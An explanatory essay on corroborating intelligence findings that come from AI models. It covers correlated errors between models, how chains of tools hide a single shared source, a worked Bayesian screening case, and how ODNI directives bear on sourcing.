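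A second classifier trained on the same images may have learned the same shortcut, so it would probably flag the factory too. A language model's summary of the flagged image does not corroborate the finding, even if a phrase like "features consistent with weapons production" sounds more convincing. A report from an allied service does not corroborate it either if the ally was quoting the summary.

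A report that the alert prompted needs more thought, because its value depends on how often an innocent site would have produced the same report. An intelligence officer might ask an agent whether the factory makes weapons parts. The agent, who is paid for useful information, might report guards at the gate and deliveries at night, but many paint factories have both. If the officer instead has someone collect a water sample downstream, and the laboratory doesn't know what anyone hopes to find, the result could easily come back clean. That makes the sample useful evidence even though the alert prompted it.

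Two separate sources can also share an error if the same model processes both. For example, two engineers who have never met might each mention "pumps" in separate phone calls, using a rare technical word that the translation software renders as "centrifuges" both times. The endnotes would correctly list two intercepts from two people, but both references to centrifuges would come from the same software error.

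The analyst can also introduce dependence. Hughes and colleagues warn of anchoring, in which people give too much weight to the first information they receive. Their example is an AI-enriched report of an imminent attack that keeps influencing decision-makers after human analysts have found a lower risk. An analyst who has read the classifier's alert may see an ambiguous shipping record as confirmation. Asking a colleague who has not seen the alert to assess the record first would reduce this problem.

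### How a chain of models hides a shared origin

Dependence is harder to see when one model's output becomes another's input. For example, a classifier flags the paint factory, and a language model mentions the flag in its daily imagery summary. A third tool uses the summary to link the factory to a shipping company already under investigation. A drafting system then retrieves all three documents and writes that imagery, reporting and network analysis point to weapons production. An analyst who opens each document will find that the draft describes it accurately, but all three depend on the cooling towers.

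If analysts followed the advice in ODNI's ICD 206 to cite the most original source, all three citations would lead back to one image. But this works only if each tool records what it used, and ODNI's ICD 505 requires traceability from input to output only as far as practicable. ICD 206 also tells agencies to report new types of source that do not fit its citation format, so that ODNI can consider issuing guidance. ODNI could use that clause to require every citation of an AI output to name the model that produced it and the material the model used.

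Congress has ordered some of the necessary record-keeping for a different reason. Section 3334m of the U.S. Code requires minimum guidelines for tracking which other systems are affected when an agency retrains or retires a model. This tracking is meant to keep a change to one model from breaking other systems, but it could also help an analyst discover that two apparently separate tools use the same model. The section's standards for documenting synthetic training data could help too, because a model trained on an older model's output may inherit its mistakes.

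### What agreement between models is worth

Hughes and colleagues report that one participant in the British study suggested comparing outputs across several models, along with human review. Recent research suggests that agreement between language models provides some corroboration, but much less than the number of models implies.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly is the weakest form of corroboration. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed answers that 53 people in a graduate computing class had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family by asking each question 50 times. When at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's answers to a difficult science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. That error rate is out of date because current models are far more capable, but its cause still applies, since a model that has learned something false will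 tend to repeat it.

Checking a finding with a different model helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On one leaderboard of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that similarity rises with capability. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a second good model may be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

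An agency cannot always tell from models' labels whether they are related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a whole panel is worth. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which is close to what an analyst does when deciding whether a report supports a claim. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. For a panel of k models whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of effectively independent votes is:

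k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

A correlation of 0 means that the models err independently, and 1 means that they always err together. The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the total above about 2.6.

On the main set of 1,000 questions, the panel's majority was right 72 percent of the time, almost the same as the best single model. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with the 99.99 percent expected if their errors had been independent. Unanimity was therefore informative, but an analyst who treated it as near-certainty would have been wrong about one time in eleven.

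Choosing models from different companies is the usual remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why it may achieve little. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 1 percent. With a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found within model families using one way of reading the models' internal signals, the figure rises to 4.2 percent. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation to 0.26, which would give 3.3 percent. Halving each model's error rate within the same family would give about 2 percent, so accuracy helps more than variety in this example. In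 their tests of 15 models, pairing different families did not consistently change how many false claims both models accepted. In the worst case, 37 percent of the claims that two models' written answers agreed on were false.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that does not require knowing the correct answer. The tester gives each model a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two." A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. An analyst could do this with "the shipment left before the inspection" and "the shipment left after the inspection." If two models each accept both versions, their agreement on either one does not corroborate it. The check cannot detect an error when both models accept the false version and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

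In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including leading models of mid-2026, and found that all of them failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. This shared failure rate of 5.2 percent was more than twice what the correlations between pairs of models predicted. Voting, or any other method that picks one of the models' answers, cannot produce a correct answer to such a problem. Chen concludes that combining models helps when they fail on different questions, and that simply adding more models does not.

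None of these studies used intelligence reports, and an agency's models could be more or less alike than the ones tested. Until an agency has measured how often its models err together on its own material, it should treat models that agree as a single, somewhat more reliable source. Disagreement is often more useful, because it means at least one model is wrong and shows a reviewer what to check.

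### One case worked through

An agency uses a classifier to screen images of 1,000 industrial sites, 5 of which do weapons work. The classifier flags 90 percent of weapons sites (its sensitivity) and 5 percent of ordinary sites (its false-positive rate). On average, it flags 4.5 of the 5 weapons sites and about 50 of the 995 ordinary sites, so about 8 percent of the roughly 54 flagged sites do weapons work.

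The agency also has reporting from human sources who know nothing about the classifier. They have described suspicious purchases at 60 percent of weapons sites and 6 percent of ordinary ones, so such a report is ten times as likely at a weapons site. On average, 2.7 weapons sites and 3 ordinary ones among those flagged will have a report, so a flagged site with a report has about a 48 percent chance of being a weapons site.

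Intercepted calls are another independent source. They contain incriminating conversations about half of the weapons sites and a tenth of the others, a ratio of five. On average, 1.35 weapons sites and 0.3 ordinary sites have a flag, a human report and an incriminating intercept, so a site with all three has about an 82 percent chance of being a weapons site.

The same calculation is quicker with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A flagged site has odds of about 1 to 11. Multiplying by ten for the human report gives about 10 to 11, and multiplying by five for the intercept gives about 50 to 11, or a probability of about 82 percent. Multiplying is valid only if errors in the human report, the intercept and the classifier are independent of one another.

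If the supposed intercept report turns out only to summarize the imagery, its contents would be the same whether or not the site was real. Its likelihood ratio is therefore one, and the probability that the site is real stays at about 48 percent.

| Evidence about the site | Chance it is real | American term | British term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's flag | 8% | very unlikely | none; between "remote chance" and "highly unlikely" |
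| Flag and independent human report | 48% | roughly even chance | realistic possibility |
| Flag, human report and independent intercept | 82% | very likely | highly likely |
| Flag, human report and restated imagery | 48% | roughly even chance | realistic possibility |

The last two rows could look identical in an assessment, with three endnotes each. A minister might approve sanctions or a raid on a site that is "highly likely" to make weapons, but hold back if it is only a "realistic possibility."

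Most sources fall between full independence and mere repetition. If the intercepts came from a unit that had seen the imagery and interpreted the calls partly based on it, their ratio might be two instead of five. The chance would then be about 64 percent, or "likely" on both scales.

If a second classifier had the same error rates as the first and erred independently, a site that both flagged would have a 62 percent chance of being real. If their errors had the 0.39 correlation of Kohli's language models, the chance would be only about 17 percent. The analyst would see two flags either way, but the right American term for the chance that the site is real would be "likely" in the first case and "very unlikely" in the second.

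If an analyst checks ten unrelated databases, and each has a 6 percent chance of containing something suspicious about an innocent site, the chance of finding at least one such item is 46 percent. An analyst who stops at the first hit and cites only that will therefore "corroborate" nearly half of the false alarms. Searches that find nothing are also evidence. In the worked case, the lack of a human report lowers a flagged site's chance of being real from 8 percent to less than 4. ODNI's ICD 203 requires products to acknowledge significant contrary information, and finding nothing in a good source can qualify.

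The figures are much less certain than they look, since nobody would know that exactly 5 of the 1,000 sites do weapons work. If only 2 did, the final probability would be 64 percent instead of 82. If 10 did, it would be 90 percent. The ratios of ten and five would also be estimates, based on each source's record where one exists. This doubt belongs in the statement of confidence, where an analyst could write: "This site very likely does weapons work. Our confidence is moderate, because we do not know how many such sites the country has."

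### The cost of checking

Hughes and colleagues warn that checking by hand can use up the time that AI saves, and the screening case shows how. If an analyst needs an hour to examine a site's images without AI, 1,000 sites take 125 eight-hour days. If investigating each flagged site thoroughly takes two days, the 54 flagged sites take 108 days. The classifier then saves 17 days, minus the time spent testing and maintaining it.

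Checking in stages would take about 26 days instead of 108. A two-hour search of existing human reporting on each flagged site would take less than 14 days in total and narrow the list to about 6 sites with supporting reports. Investigating those thoroughly would take another 12 days.

However, human sources have not reported on 40 percent of the weapons sites. An office that dropped every site without a report would therefore lose, on average, almost two real weapons sites that the classifier had found. It should instead put the sites without reports last in the queue and tell readers that it has not ruled them out.

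How much checking an AI-derived finding needs depends on how it will be used. If it only helps an analyst decide which report to read first, checking it separately would usually waste time. A finding that could lead to a strike, a public accusation or the end of a treaty deserves the full investigation, even if that takes all the time the software saved.

### When no second source exists

Some findings can't be corroborated in the ordinary way. A model might infer from millions of payments that a small trading company is a front for a missile program. No analyst could find the pattern by hand, no agent works at the company, and its staff never discuss the program by phone. A strict two-source rule would keep such findings out of assessments, including the correct ones, and might encourage analysts to count a restatement of the finding as a second source.

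New collection is the best way to corroborate a finding when there is time. ODNI's ICD 203 says analysts should identify critical gaps and work with collectors to fill them. To keep the new evidence independent, the agency could give collectors a list that mixes the company the model flagged with similar companies it did not, without saying which one was flagged. If collectors report suspicious behavior at every company, their reports are little evidence against the flagged one. But collection can endanger agents or alert the target, so a weak lead may not justify it.

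The agency can also test the method instead of the individual finding. It could record the next 20 companies the model names and wait for customs seizures or defectors to show how many are fronts. If 10 are, an analyst has some basis for giving the next one roughly even odds. The test may take years, and it fails if customs officers searched those companies only because the model had named them.

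When a mistake would have serious consequences, the safest choice is to use the finding only as a lead, as the officials in the British exercise preferred. But it is hard to keep the lead from influencing the later judgment. An analyst who knows that the model flagged the company may raise "unlikely" to "likely" on weak new evidence and cite only that evidence. The working file should therefore record what the analyst would conclude without the model.

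Analysts can reasonably publish with lower confidence when readers need to know now, but they need to explain the label, as in "low confidence, because the only evidence came from one system that we cannot interpret." Lowering the confidence level also doesn't correct a wrong likelihood. If a flagged industrial site has an 8 percent chance of doing weapons work, that work is "very unlikely," and calling it "likely, with low confidence" would still mislead readers.

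An unlikely finding can still deserve a place in the assessment. For example, an 8 percent chance of a missile attack tomorrow would justify a phone call tonight. Under ICD 203's standard on alternatives, an analyst can present an uncorroborated finding as a possibility and list what would confirm or refute it. In a crisis, ODNI's ICD 206 lets an agency issue a product without full sourcing information if it reissues the product with that information within 30 days. That deadline applies to documenting the sources an analyst already has, and no rule sets a deadline for finding another source.
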